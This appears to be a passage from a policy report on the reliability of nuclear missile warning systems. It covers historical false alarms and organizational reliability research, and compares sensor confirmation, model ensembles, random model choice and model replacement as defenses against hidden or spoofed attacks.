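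One of his examples comes from missile warning, where a backup meant to prevent a false warning could have caused one. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed if its communications failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, the base might have gone silent while sensors detected a nuclear blast, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

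Todd La Porte and other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic. They found that organizations could run dangerous systems very reliably with overlapping checks, constant training and staff who felt free to report mistakes. La Porte objected that Sagan had credited the researchers with a claim they had not made, that such organizations could avoid accidents altogether.

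Checks on the warning system have caused false alarms as well as exposed them. A software test and equipment that checked the communication lines caused the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, and a second data route showed that they were false. Marsh argued in 1985 that the system's complexity protects against isolated failures but not against several at once, and that it may amplify mistakes when forces are on alert.

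A backup is therefore most useful if it shares as little as possible with the part it checks. A second sensor with its own data route is more independent than a fourth model on the same computer. Every decision may also depend on two new parts, a random number generator and a scheduler that switches models, so the system should fall back on one well-tested model if either fails.

Large models need electricity and cooling, and either can become a weak point. Hayes recounts 2011 testimony by the head of Strategic Command that its old headquarters had three chillers and no spare, so staff had to start shutting down computers if one failed. Burst water pipes also caused major outages there that winter. The command moved to a new building in 2018, but several models in one room would still share the same power and cooling.

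### The four defenses compared

The entries on hiding and spoofing assume the attacker knows the defense. The delay is the time each defense adds before leaders receive an assessment.

| Defense | Hiding an attack | Spoofing an attack | Accidental false alarms | Delay | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared and radar must both confirm | Blocking confirmation takes only one sensor, though the other still raises an alarm | Much harder, except with a real rocket | Far fewer, unless one cause affects both | Several minutes, sometimes too long | Engineers can test each sensor alone, but joint errors are rare and hard to measure |
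| Ensemble of different models | Harder if the models have different blind spots and the rule doesn't require all to agree | Harder if one model can't raise an alarm alone | Fewer with a majority vote, more if any one model can raise an alarm | Almost none, unless staff have to settle disagreements | Each model and the combined system |
| Random choice of model or threshold | Harder to hide a whole raid if the system draws for every missile | Harder for one attempt, but fresh draws help someone who keeps trying | Average of the options, with errors scattered over time | Almost none | Each option separately, with a log of every draw |
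| Replacement over time | Harder with stolen knowledge, unless new models inherit the blind spot | Harder with stolen knowledge, and an old trick may stop working | May rise or fall with each new model | None, if the switch goes smoothly | New tests and certification for each replacement |
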